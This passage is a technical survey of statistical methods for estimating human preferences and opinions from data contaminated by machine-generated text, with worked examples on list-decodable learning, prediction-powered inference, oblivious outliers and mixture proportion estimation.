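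Charikar and colleagues' guarantee has the same form. If the human data has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the best of their candidates is within about σ/√h of the true mean, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. In *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that this rate is essentially the best possible without further assumptions. If the data is Gaussian, a much smaller error is possible, of order σ√log(1/h), because a Gaussian has few extreme points for a misleading slice to contain. Its most extreme fifth on one side averages only 1.4σ from the mean, and its most extreme hundredth averages 2.7σ.

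For opinions, the strength of this guarantee depends on the number of questions and how closely their answers are related. If people's answers to the 100 questions are independent, σ is at most 0.5, and σ/√h is about 1.1 at h = 0.2. This distance is the square root of the summed squared errors across all 100 questions, so the typical error on one question is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. With only one question, a bound of 1.1 would guarantee nothing, because a share always lies between 0 and 1.

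The result is weaker when answers line up along a political axis. If half of people answered yes to all 100 questions and the other half answered no to all of them, σ would be 5 and the guaranteed distance about 11. Two sets of 100 shares can't be more than 10 apart, so the guarantee would rule nothing out. Real surveys fall somewhere between this case and independent answers, where the guarantee is most informative.

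Until late 2025, every known list for Gaussian data had an error of at least the order of σ√log(1/h), which grows as h shrinks. Chen and colleagues showed that a longer list can reach any accuracy. With σ set to 1, a list that contains an answer within ε of the truth needs about

L = exp(C × log²(1/h) / ε²)

entries, where C is a constant. They also proved that no list can be much shorter. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions, which nobody had known before. It grows very fast with accuracy, though. Taking C as 1 for illustration, at h = 0.2 the list has 13 entries for ε = 1, about 32,000 for ε = 0.5 and about 10¹¹² for ε = 0.1. High accuracy is therefore possible in principle, but only moderate accuracy comes with a list that anyone could write down.

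### Lists that exist but are hard to compute

Learning a reward model is harder than estimating an average because the model has to learn how judgments depend on the features of a text, which is closer to regression. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) showed that a number of examples proportional to d/h³ contains enough information for a good list, where d is the number of features. At h = 0.2, that is 125 examples per feature, up to a constant. But to find the list, the best algorithm in their comparison needs a number of examples that grows like d/h raised to a power of order 1/h⁴, and 1/h⁴ is 625 at h = 0.2.

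They also give evidence that much of this cost is unavoidable. A statistical query algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples, and many standard methods can work this way. Any such algorithm for the regression problem needs resources that grow at least as fast as d to a power of order 1/√h, which increases as h falls. This exponent is far below that of the known algorithms, so there may be room for better methods. An algorithm outside this class might also avoid the barrier.

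The theory is even weaker for reward models, which developers train by minimizing a logistic loss under the Bradley-Terry model. Charikar and colleagues work through an example with this loss and find that their general bound becomes "essentially vacuous". The bound allows an excess loss of order 1/√h, which is 2.2 at h = 0.2, whereas a model that treats every comparison as a coin toss has a loss of 0.69. The results on short lists therefore apply to average opinions, not to reward models as developers train them.

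### Choosing from the list

The learner cannot choose the right candidate from a short list using the corpus alone. Charikar and colleagues add a trusted sample in what they call the semi-verified model, where the learner has k "verified" data points, known to come from the human population, as well as the large untrusted dataset.

Choosing among the candidates takes very few trusted answers. In the example of notice periods, the five clusters lay 10 days apart. If genuine answers scatter around the human average with a standard deviation of 3 days, a single trusted answer is nearest to the right candidate at least nine times in ten. The average of three trusted answers is nearest to a wrong one less than once in 200 times.

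More generally, the chance that a given wrong candidate fits the trusted data better than the right one falls exponentially with k, the number of trusted points. Any of the m−1 wrong candidates could fit better, so k has to grow only with the logarithm of m. Since m is of order 1/h, about log(1/h) trusted points are enough, up to a constant that depends on how far apart the candidates are. Reducing h from 0.2 to 0.01 multiplies the number of candidates by 20 but the number of trusted points by less than 3.

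Conversely, if k trusted points would be enough to learn from, a learner without any can draw random groups of k points from the corpus and compute an answer from each. A group of three is entirely human with probability h³, or 1 in 125 at h = 0.2, so a list of a few hundred answers will very probably include one based only on human data.

Trusted points only select from the list, so the result is no more accurate than the best candidate. Selecting from the long lists of Chen and colleagues takes on the order of log(L)/ε² trusted points, or about 41 for h = 0.2 and ε = 0.5 with the constants again set to 1. Estimating the averages on 100 questions to the same overall accuracy from trusted respondents alone would take about 400. At ε = 0.1 the figures are about 26,000 and 10,000, so the corpus no longer helps. The corpus saves trusted data only when the number of questions is larger than log(L).

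### Many judgments from each rater

List-decodable learning treats a person's answers as a point in space and looks for clusters. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) uses the combinations of answers directly and works with a much smaller share of human answers.

Their setting has n items, each with a true yes-or-no value, such as whether the population of interest approves of an act. Each rater judges r items chosen at random. A share h of the raters is reliable, and a reliable rater gets each item wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The remaining raters may answer in any way and may coordinate. The learner also receives the true values of a limited number of randomly chosen items. Meister and Valiant prove that the learner can then recover the values of nearly all n items, given enough raters, if

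h > 1/(2−2p)^r

The threshold comes from a counting argument. A rater who judges r items can return 2^r patterns of yes and no, so the average share of raters per pattern is 1/2^r. A reliable rater judges every item correctly with probability (1−p)^r, so at least h(1−p)^r of all raters return the correct pattern, whatever the unreliable ones do. When h is above the threshold, the correct pattern has a larger share than average.

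The learner therefore rules out every pattern whose share is average or less. This never removes the correct pattern. Because the shares cannot all be above average, the learner rules out at least one incorrect pattern of values for every group of r items.

Below are the smallest human shares for which the theorem works.

| Judgments per rater (r) | No errors (p = 0) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
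|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.309 | 0.391 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.171 | 0.244 | 0.364 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.001 (1/1,024) | 0.003 (about 1/357) | 0.009 | 0.035 |

With one judgment per rater and no errors, the limit is the usual one half. Each further judgment from the same rater lowers it by a constant factor. At h = 0.2, three judgments per rater are enough if reliable raters err at most 10 percent of the time, and five are enough if they err at most 30 percent of the time.

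The threshold is also exact. With r = 2, no errors and h = 0.25, reliable raters supply the correct pattern in a quarter of responses, and the others can supply each of the three wrong patterns in a quarter of responses. All four patterns are equally common for every pair of items, so the dataset contains no information about which one is correct.

Ruling out one combination per group seems like very little to work with. Meister and Valiant's method for turning it into answers is easiest to follow for r = 2:

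1. For two items x and y, suppose the learner has ruled out "x yes, y no". If x is yes, then y must be yes as well. Whichever combination is ruled out, one of the two values of x settles the value of y.
2. Across all the other items, at least one of the two values of x therefore settles half of them or more. Meister and Valiant call this the optimistic value of x, and the opposite value the pessimistic one.
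3. The learner guesses that every item has its pessimistic value, and checks the guess against randomly chosen trusted items.
4. If all the checks agree, the guess is right for nearly all items. If 5 percent of the guesses were wrong, 60 random checks would all agree less than 5 percent of the time.
5. If a check disagrees, the learner has found an item with its optimistic value. That single item settles at least half of the others.
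6. The learner repeats the procedure on whatever remains until only a small fraction of items is left.

For larger r, the method starts with groups of r items and works down to groups of r−1, r−2 and so on, each time assuming that the optimistic case is false. When a trusted item contradicts the result, the method works back up to find which assumption failed. It does not guarantee that every item will be right. For example, if the raters' answers rule out only "no to all r items", up to r−1 items might still be no, and finding them could require checking almost every item.

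### What the threshold costs

No real dataset could have enough raters to reach the figure of 1 in 1,024. The method examines every group of r items and needs enough raters for each one, so the number of raters required is on the order of n^r, where n is the number of items. A set of 1,000 items contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

Small cases are less extreme, but even 100 items contain 161,700 groups of three. Reliably distinguishing a pattern with a share of 0.2 from the cutoff of 0.125 in every group takes roughly 700 raters per group, or more than 100 million in total. A large platform might get that many raters, but a survey could not. Meister and Valiant contrast their result with the earlier one by Steinhardt and colleagues, which needs only about as many raters as items but requires each rater to judge a number of items that grows as 1/h³, and even faster as the tolerated error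 shrinks. Whether one method can work with both few raters and few judgments from each is an open question.

The number of trusted items needed doesn't depend on n, but it can be large. Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm needs on the order of 2^(2r)/ε, where ε is the tolerated fraction of wrong answers. Ignoring constant factors, that is more than 20 million items for r = 10 and ε = 0.05, while a slower procedure needs only several hundred.

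The data must also show which judgments came from the same rater, and preference datasets often don't. Pooled totals, such as the share of all answers that endorse each item, are not enough because they reduce the problem to the case r = 1. On the web, a document that judges several matters could stand in for a rater, though its author chose those matters rather than drawing them at random.

Finally, the theorem treats human disagreement as error. If 70 percent of people approve of an act, the "true value" is yes and p is 0.3. The method recovers the majority's view of each act but not the size of the majority. The theorem also assumes that a rater's errors are independent, but someone who disagrees with the majority on one political question is likely to disagree with it on the next.

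Noise is an even greater obstacle in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, where Zeng and Shen (2023) study a crowd in which only a minority of workers, a fraction h, are reliable and the rest are adversarial. Their learner can put the same question to several workers and occasionally consult a trusted judge. Adversaries alone can't produce agreement much above 1−h, so the learner accepts any answer with more agreement than that. When agreement is lower, it asks the trusted judge and drops the workers who were wrong. The number of trusted answers stays constant as the amount to learn grows, and the method also handles pairwise comparisons. But the reliable workers' error rate has to be below h/16, which is 1.25 percent at h = 0.2, and people disagree about values far more often than that.

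### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A trusted sample can also measure how far machine judgments are off. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large set of machine labels with a small set of human labels for some of the same items. The estimate is

average machine label on the large set + average of (human label − machine label) on the small set

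The second term estimates the machine's bias and removes it. The result is right on average no matter how biased the machine is, as long as the small set is a random sample of the same kind of items.

As an example, take 50,000 descriptions of disputes, with the aim of estimating how often people would say that the narrator was in the wrong. A machine labels all 50,000, and people label a separate random sample of 500, which the machine labels as well. People say yes half the time. The machine agrees with them on 80 percent of the items, and its errors are balanced, with 10 percent in each direction. The variance of the estimate is then

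0.25/50,000 + 0.20/500 = 0.000405

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no label that is yes half the time. The 0.20 is the variance of the difference between the human and machine labels, which is 1 or −1 on a fifth of the items and 0 on the rest. The average of n human labels alone has a variance of 0.25/n, which equals 0.000405 when n is about 617. The 50,000 machine labels therefore reduce the variance as much as about 117 more human labels would. Adding more machine labels could raise the equivalent number of human labels from 617 to at most 625, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels.

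Scatter, not bias, makes the machine's labels less useful. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) subtracts the square of the bias from the rate of disagreement. If the machine still disagreed with people on 20 percent of items, but only by labeling "yes" what they labeled "no", the same 500 human labels would be worth about 771. This suits the low-noise, high-bias data that Lambert describes, because a steady bias is the easiest error to remove with a small human sample.

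A refinement gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. The table shows what 500 human labels are worth with each version, for the same 50,000 items and balanced errors.

| Agreement between machine and people | Simple correction | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 413 | 594 |
| 80 percent | 617 | 777 |
| 90 percent | 1,220 | 1,365 |
| 95 percent | 2,381 | 2,525 |

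At 70 percent agreement, the simple version is worse than ignoring the machine's labels. If the analyst knows the right weight, the weighted version is never worse than ignoring them, at any level of agreement. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such studies, and they reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the machine's labels carry no information.

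The learner doesn't need to know h, because the method treats the cheaper label as a black box. That label could come from a machine, a person or an unknown mixture of the two. Someone with a preference dataset of doubtful origin could draw 500 of its comparisons at random, have trusted people judge them again, and use the differences to correct an average over the whole dataset, such as how often people prefer the longer answer. The method doesn't correct the label on each comparison.

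### The limit of a factor of two

How much can machine labels save at best? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can make human labels go further than a factor of

1/(1−ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and the machine label. The proof covers yes-or-no labels on randomly sampled items, and the weighted version of prediction-powered inference reaches the limit when machine labels are plentiful. In the example with 80 percent agreement, ρ is 0.6 and the limit is 1.56, or about 781 labels.

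Their main theorem covers an older AI model judging a new one. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the new model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, so machine labels can at most double the value of the human ones. For opinions, the success rate corresponds to the share of human labels that are "yes", so the condition means that the machine predicts people's answers no better than always guessing "yes" would.

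This standard is hard to meet on questions where people nearly all agree. If 90 percent of human labels are yes and the machine agrees with 90 percent of them, with balanced errors, the machine labels make 500 human labels worth only about 620. When people divide evenly, the same rate of agreement makes them worth 1,365, as in the table, because the condition of the theorem no longer holds. Dorner and colleagues also prove that for any rate of agreement from one half up to, but not including, 1, there are cases in which the machine labels save no human labels, so a high rate alone guarantees no savings.

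They calculated the best possible savings in labels on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench contains experts' preferences between answers from six models, which is closer to a judgment of value. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the savings factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU it was often much smaller, and with yes-or-no labels it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may correlate better with human labels and save more of them, but the general limit of 1/(1−ρ²) still applies.

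Better models can raise ρ only so far, because some of the variation in human labels comes from disagreement among people. If people split 60 to 40 on every item, a label based only on the item cannot match a randomly chosen person more than 60 percent of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking language models. With a perfect judge, the share of comparisons that go to people could shrink towards zero, but even a very accurate judge does not reproduce each person's noisy preferences, so human judgments must still be collected.

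*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that when a judge favours long answers, its comparisons alone cannot show whether those answers are better or the judge is merely biased towards length. A few trusted labels make it possible to test for this bias. Among the fifteen judges in the study, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most advanced ones, so the test has to be repeated for each judge.

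*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures the value of language models' survey predictions by how many human respondents they replace. On an evenly divided question, for example, a model whose predicted shares are typically off by 5 percentage points is about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people. Adding more models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If a thousand models all share the same 5-point error, together they are still no more accurate than that sample. In the study, leading models improved substantially when they received human answers from the same survey.

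### Where trusted people come from

All these methods depend on a trusted sample that is actually human. A few hundred answers can be collected by interview or under supervision. Hiring raters online is cheaper but less certain, since some paid raters pass the work to a chatbot. If up to 10 percent of the trusted sample might be synthetic, Horowitz and Manski's bounds apply to it. For example, if 60 percent of the sample gives a particular answer, the true share among humans could be anywhere from 56 to 67 percent, even before sampling error. Better checks on the respondents would narrow that range, whereas a larger sample would only reduce the sampling error.

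The number of human answers needed also rises with the number of questions. A correction measured on questions about education does not automatically carry over to questions about immigration, where the machine's errors may be different. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier surveys with both human and machine answers to decide how many human answers to buy for each new question within a budget.

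The choice of trusted people also determines whose values the learner recovers. Meister and Valiant illustrate their theorem with a market research dataset that doesn't record who the customers were. A company that wants to know what students like can hire some students to rate a limited number of products, then use the dataset to recover students' opinions of nearly all of them. If it hired pensioners instead, it would recover pensioners' opinions from the same dataset, provided they too made up a large enough share of the customers. If the trusted people are contractors like those behind InstructGPT, the method recovers the values of whatever part of the population shares their views.

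A population with two opposed camps needs a trusted sample from each, because no single set of "true values" describes both. Each camp must then clear the threshold by itself. If people make up a fifth of the raters and divide into two equal camps, each camp's share is 0.1. With an error rate of 10 percent within a camp, the number of judgments needed from each rater rises from three to four, and the number of raters needed rises by a factor of about n. The method requires more linked data to learn the values of smaller groups, and a minority that makes up 5 percent of the human raters would have a share of 0.01.

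## Theory: contamination that is independent of the truth or comes from a known source

The proofs that no learner can cope with a synthetic majority all assume that the machines' answers could look exactly like the answers people would give if they held different views. Some kinds of contamination rule this out, and the limit of one half on the synthetic share then changes or disappears. This can happen when the errors are unrelated to the items they fall on, or when the learner can sample the source of the synthetic data.

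### Errors that ignore the item

Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers, and each rating is a weighted sum of d features of the answer, such as its honesty and its length. The learner wants the weights, which show how much people care about each feature. In symbols,

y = x·β + η

where y is the rating, x the list of features, β the list of weights and η an error. In a share h of the ratings the error is small, at most 1 in either direction. An adversary chooses the other errors and can make them as large as it likes. The contamination is oblivious if the adversary has to choose the errors without regard to x.

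The median shows why this helps. Suppose that 1,000 answers to the question about notice periods include 100 from people, all close to 30 days. If the other 900 are too high as often as they are too low, about 450 lie above 30 and about 450 below, so the median falls among the human answers. An adversary can move it far only by putting most of the 900 on the same side. In regression, the features can provide this balance. An error that is independent of the features is as likely to affect a long answer as a short one, so on average it neither raises nor lowers the weight on length.

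d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, use an estimator that minimizes the Huber loss, named after the same Peter Huber as the contamination model. If t is the gap between a rating and the model's prediction, the loss is

Φ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ 2, and 2|t| − 2 otherwise

Ordinary least squares uses the loss t²/2 for errors of every size, so a rating that is off by 3,000 pulls on the weights a thousand times as hard as one that is off by 3, whereas under the Huber loss both pull equally hard.

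At the true weights, the clean ratings have gaps near zero, while the oblivious errors are spread out and unrelated to the features. If the learner moves the weights slightly away from the truth, the clean ratings' gaps grow in a pattern that follows the features, and together these ratings pull the weights back. Ratings with gaps well beyond 2 pull as hard as before, and their pulls largely cancel.

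The clean ratings pull back with a strength proportional to h. After the cancellation, random pulls of order √(d/n) remain, where n is the number of ratings. Dividing the second by the first gives the error in the weights:

√(d/n) / h = √(d/(h²n))

d'Orsi and colleagues prove this rate for features that follow a standard Gaussian distribution, once n exceeds a constant times d/h². The estimator is consistent, meaning that its error goes to zero, whenever n grows faster than d/h². This holds even if h shrinks towards zero along the way, and the learner doesn't need to know h. No estimator can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor.

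With d = 100 features and h = 0.1, d/h² is 10,000, so the method starts to work at sample sizes of that order. Ignoring constants, a million ratings give an error of about 0.1, and 100 million give about 0.01. Without labels showing which ratings are human, the million ratings, which include 100,000 human ones, are only as informative as 10,000 human ratings alone.

Fewer ratings are enough if people care about only a few of the features. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaces d with k log d, where k is the number of features that matter. For k = 5, the number of ratings needed falls from 10,000 to about 2,300. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where clean ratings have no error. In that case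 d/h ratings, or 1,000 in the example, are enough in principle, but the best known fast algorithms still need d/h². The paper gives evidence that fast algorithms cannot close this gap. The gap hardly matters for human ratings, because people's judgments are noisy, and with noisy clean data every method needs on the order of d/h² ratings.

Other kinds of structure help less. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, study how to estimate an average when the bad values follow the same distribution as the good ones, except for arbitrary shifts. For many distributions, the error can then go to zero as the sample grows, whereas in Huber's worst case even an unlimited sample leaves an error on the order of the contaminated share. But the theorem requires a clean majority, and the number of values needed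 depends on the shape of the distribution. For a contaminated share of 0.4 and a target error of 0.1, the formulas give about 1,600 values for the sharply peaked Laplace distribution and about 9 million for a Gaussian, with all constants set to 1.

### Why machine ratings rarely qualify

Oblivious contamination is a stricter condition than it first appears. The error is the difference between the recorded rating and the one people would have given. For this error to be independent of the answer, a machine would have to reproduce people's rating of every answer and then add an unrelated amount. Independence is plausible for damaged images, one of the standard applications, because the damage often has little to do with the original picture.

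A language model that rates answers by its own standards does not meet the condition. If people prefer short answers and the model rates long ones higher, its error grows with length. The data are then a mixture of two regressions, and the learner can again recover only a short list of candidates. Even a machine that rates at random does not meet the condition, because its error includes the human rating with the sign reversed. The estimated weights then shrink towards zero, although they keep their proportions if the features are independent and Gaussian.

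Uniform leniency is harmless for many purposes, because a model that rates every answer three points too high changes the average rating but not the weights. *Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to models that pass the weighted sum through a curve, such as the S-shaped one in the Bradley-Terry model. Its algorithm works even when most of the data is corrupted. It returns a single answer, or a list if two candidates predict nearly the same labels apart from a constant shift.

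The result still does not apply to pairwise preferences and is better suited to graded ratings. A recorded choice is either 0 or 1, so an error can only turn a true 1 into a 0 or a true 0 into a 1, which means the error depends on the truth.

Two further conditions matter for values. First, the errors must be independent of one another. d'Orsi and colleagues give a counterexample in which one coin toss decides whether all the errors are positive or all are negative, so no amount of data can determine the answer. A dataset whose machine ratings all come from one model has a similar problem, because the model repeats the same bias throughout. Second, the evidence about each feature must be spread over many items. If a moral consideration comes up in only five answers and h is 0.1, there is a 59 percent chance that none of the five ratings is human.

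### Subtracting a source that the learner can sample

A learner often can find out what machines prefer by asking them. Rearranging the mixture formula from the introduction gives

P_human = (P_observed − (1−h) × P_synthetic) / h

This calculation gave 0.9 in the running example, with h = 0.2, a pooled preference of 0.5 and a machine preference of 0.4. The formula doesn't require the machines' errors to be random or independent of anything, and it works for any h above zero. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes the same calculation in radiation detection, where physicists subtract the known spectrum of a source from a detector reading to recover the unknown background.

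The formula's weakness is that it divides by h. If the learner measures the machines' preference as 0.42 instead of 0.40, the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.82. The formula multiplies an error in the machines' preference by (1−h)/h, which is 4 at h = 0.2, 9 at h = 0.1 and 19 at h = 0.05. Wrongly setting h to 0.25 also changes the answer, to (0.5 − 0.3)/0.25 = 0.8.

Random sampling error also grows. With 10,000 comparisons from the corpus and 10,000 from the machines, the standard error of the answer is about 0.032, the same as from about 90 comparisons by people. Machine comparisons cost little, but even an unlimited number of them would make the 10,000 corpus comparisons only as precise as 144 comparisons by people.

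Another form of the equation shows what survives when h is unknown:

P_human − P_synthetic = (P_observed − P_synthetic) / h

Dividing the gap by h can't change its sign or make it smaller. The human rate must therefore be on the same side of the machine rate as the pooled rate is, and at least as far from it. In the example, a learner who knows only, besides the pooled data, that machines choose A 40 percent of the time can conclude that people choose it at least half the time. With the pooled data alone and a synthetic share of up to 0.8, the human rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

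### Estimating the human share

The same example also sets a lower limit on h. The human preference cannot exceed 1, so h must be at least 1/6. If h were 0.15, for instance, the formula would give a human preference of 1.07. The example sets no upper limit, since the corpus could be entirely human with a preference of 0.5.

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows that this is a general problem. The learner has one sample from a known source, such as machine text, and another from a mixture that includes that source. Estimating each source's share of the mixture is called mixture proportion estimation. It has no unique answer without further assumptions, because any human text that resembles machine text could equally be machine text.

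Their solution is a condition that later work, including *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), calls irreducibility. The human distribution is irreducible with respect to the machine one if no part of it, however small, is a copy of the machine distribution. Roughly, machines must produce some kind of text that people almost never do. To find the synthetic share, divide each kind of text's frequency in the corpus by its frequency in machine text, and take the smallest result.

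Suppose a stock phrase appears in 30 percent of machine documents and in no human ones. If 24 percent of the corpus contains it, the synthetic share is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. Now suppose that people use the phrase in 3 percent of their documents. The corpus frequency rises to 24.6 percent, and the same calculation gives a synthetic share of 0.82. Zhu and colleagues give the exact size of this bias. In terms of h, it is

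estimated h = h × (1 − r)

where r is the smallest ratio of human to machine frequency, here 0.1. The estimate of h is therefore 0.18, and subtraction gives a human preference of 0.96 instead of 0.9. Whenever irreducibility fails in this way, the estimated human share is too low and people appear to differ from machines more than they do.

The judgment under study usually makes a poor marker. In the running example, people choose B one sixth as often as machines do. Estimating h from these choices would give 1/6 and imply that everyone prefers A. The learner needs a separate marker, such as a feature of style, and h must be the same for documents about this question as for those used to estimate it.

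Zhu and colleagues also show how to correct the estimate when the learner knows the source of some of the text. If an investigation found that machines wrote 97.6 percent of the documents with the stock phrase, multiplying 0.82 by 0.976 would give the true synthetic share of 0.8.

*Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) points out that two sources can overlap completely and still meet the condition. Its example is two bell curves with different centres, where the known source's curve is at least as wide as the other. Machine text tends to be more uniform than human writing, a property that Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, use to detect it. The example therefore suggests starting from a known sample of human writing rather than machine text. People may write some things that are almost absent from machine text, even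 if the reverse is rare.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

A learner may also want to know which documents are human. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Here the known class can be machine text and the mixture is the corpus. The learner trains the classifier to separate the two, even though the corpus contains machine text as well. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this works with the identity

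P_observed(x) / P_synthetic(x) = (1−h) + h × P_human(x) / P_synthetic(x)

The left side increases whenever the ratio on the right does. Ranking documents by how much more typical they are of the corpus than of the machine sample therefore puts them in the same order as ranking them by how human they are. The ranking requires neither human examples nor a value for h.

The classifier also gives a safe lower limit on h. Suppose it labels 98 percent of the machine sample as machine text, but only 83 percent of the corpus. It should also flag 98 percent of the machine text in the corpus, so the synthetic share can't exceed 0.83/0.98, or 0.847, and h is at least 0.153. With an allowance for sampling error, this gives the upper limit L on the synthetic share that Horowitz and Manski's bounds need. The limit doesn't depend on irreducibility, but the machine sample must represent the machine text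 in the corpus. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper limit on h holds for every pair of distributions, except in special cases such as a finite set of possible texts.

### What real machine text does to these estimates

Ren and colleagues tested the approach on scientific abstracts and machine rewrites of them. When trained on suitable text, classifiers separated the two almost perfectly, even from single sentences. Detectors trained on one model's output often missed text from another, but positive-unlabelled learners adapted once the unlabelled text included the new model's output. The results are encouraging for detecting authorship in one narrow genre, but the experiments did not test whether a learner can recover values.

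Estimates of the share of model-written text are less reliable than this separation suggests. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) fits the mixture model to peer reviews for AI conferences. The method estimates word frequencies from reviews known to be human and from reviews that a language model wrote on request, then finds the share of model-written text that makes the corpus most probable. Because both sources are known, they only have to differ, and irreducibility is not needed. The method is moderately robust to a change of prompt.

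*Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applied a method of this kind to abstracts of Japanese research grants. The average estimated synthetic share was 0.149 for texts known to be human and 0.888 for texts known to be synthetic. In a corpus that was 80 percent synthetic, the estimates would average 0.74, so h would be estimated at 0.26 and the human preference in the running example at 0.78. An analyst who has measured the two averages can correct this bias if those averages are the same in the corpus.

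Human writing changes, so older samples may not represent current human text. Ren and colleagues trained the word-frequency method on abstracts from 2010. It attributed 2.3 percent of the sentences in human abstracts from that year to AI, but 15.1 percent of those from 2020, when the true figure was close to zero. An outdated human baseline therefore makes the human share, h, look too low. Positive-unlabelled learners that started from known machine text had a much steadier bias over the decade.

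Human baselines can also differ between groups. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates AI use by country and field, first against a pooled human baseline and then against each group's own. Under the pooled baseline, a group whose ordinary style resembles machine prose would appear to supply less human text than it does. Subtracting the estimated machine contribution would then exaggerate how far the group's views differ from the machines'.

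A real corpus contains text from many models. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) shows that the proportions of several sources are unique under a joint version of irreducibility, but models from the same family may be too similar for this result to help much. The proportions matter if the models disagree. Suppose one model chooses A with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.5. A learner who assumes that each wrote the same amount of text will put the overall probability of A in the synthetic text at 0.40. If the first model wrote 60 percent of that text, the correct figure is 0.38.

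If a model is missing from the learner's sample, the learner counts its text as human, which causes a different error. If such a model wrote a tenth of the corpus and also chose A 40 percent of the time, the learner would estimate the human share at 0.3 and the human preference for A at 0.73.

Machine drafts that people have edited belong to neither source. Suppose people wrote 20 percent of the corpus, machines wrote 60 percent, and people edited machine drafts for the remaining 20 percent. If the edited texts favour A with probability 0.7, the pooled preference is 0.56. Treating the edited texts as machine text gives a human preference of 1.2, which is obviously wrong because a probability can't exceed 1. Treating them as human text gives 0.8, which looks plausible but is an average over writers and editors.

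Prompts are a problem even with a single model, because the learner doesn't know what the model's users asked for. A slanted prompt can change the model's answer, and taking more samples from the wrong prompt makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

The table compares the effects of several failures on the running example, in which the true human preference is 0.9.

| Failure | Effect on the estimate | Resulting human preference |
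|---|---|---|
| People use the machines' stock phrase a tenth as often as machines do | Bias away from the machines | 0.96 |
| An unsampled model wrote a tenth of the corpus | Bias towards the machines | 0.73 |
| Word frequencies give h = 0.26 | Bias towards the machines | 0.78 |
| The test prompt makes machines choose A 0.02 more often | Bias, in a direction that depends on the prompt | 0.82 |
| Samples of 10,000 from the corpus and 10,000 from the machines | Wider interval, no bias | 0.84 to 0.96 |

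More data narrows only the last of these. For the others, the analyst can state how large the bias might be and widen the range to match. If the machines' preference lies between 0.38 and 0.42 and h lies between 0.18 and 0.22, the human preference is between 0.78 and 1. This range is wide, but even its low end is a large majority for A.

### Machine text depends on human values

The introduction raised the objection that machine text is derived from human text. This objection matters most here because it seems to rule out any theory that treats contamination as independent of human values.

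For oblivious contamination, the objection is right about the errors, but dependence on the truth can also help. d'Orsi and colleagues' theorem counts a rating as clean if its error is small, whoever produced it. If the human share h is 0.1 and machines match people closely on 60 percent of the items they rate, the clean share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The theorem still fails because the remaining disagreements probably depend on the subject. A model that developers have trained to be cautious will differ from people mostly on the topics that call for caution.

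Subtraction requires knowing what machines prefer, but it does not assume that their preferences are independent of human ones. If machines matched people exactly, the pooled preference would be the human one, and the formula would return it for any value of h. Close imitation makes h harder to estimate, but it also makes errors in h less harmful. If machines chose A with probability 0.85 instead of 0.4, the pooled preference would be 0.86, and setting h to 0.25 would give 0.89 instead of the 0.8 it gives when machines choose A with probability 0.4.

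It does not protect against errors in the machines' measured preference. Measuring 0.87 instead of 0.85 would still lower the answer from 0.90 to 0.82. The learner would then do better to use the uncorrected pooled figure of 0.86.

Ren and colleagues note that human text also depends on machine text, because people's writing changes as they read it. A person who comes to a view after talking to a chatbot still holds that view, so the judgment belongs in the human distribution. But if the person also picks up the chatbot's phrases, an estimate of h based on style will be too low. This dependence is even stronger when the machine text comes from the learner's own earlier models.

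Finally, subtraction discards any information about people in the machines' judgments. The 20,000 comparisons in the running example were only about as informative as 90 human ones, so a learner who can get a few hundred trusted comparisons for the same question will usually do better with prediction-powered inference. That method uses the information in the machines' judgments and doesn't require h.

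## Theory: models retrained on their own earlier output

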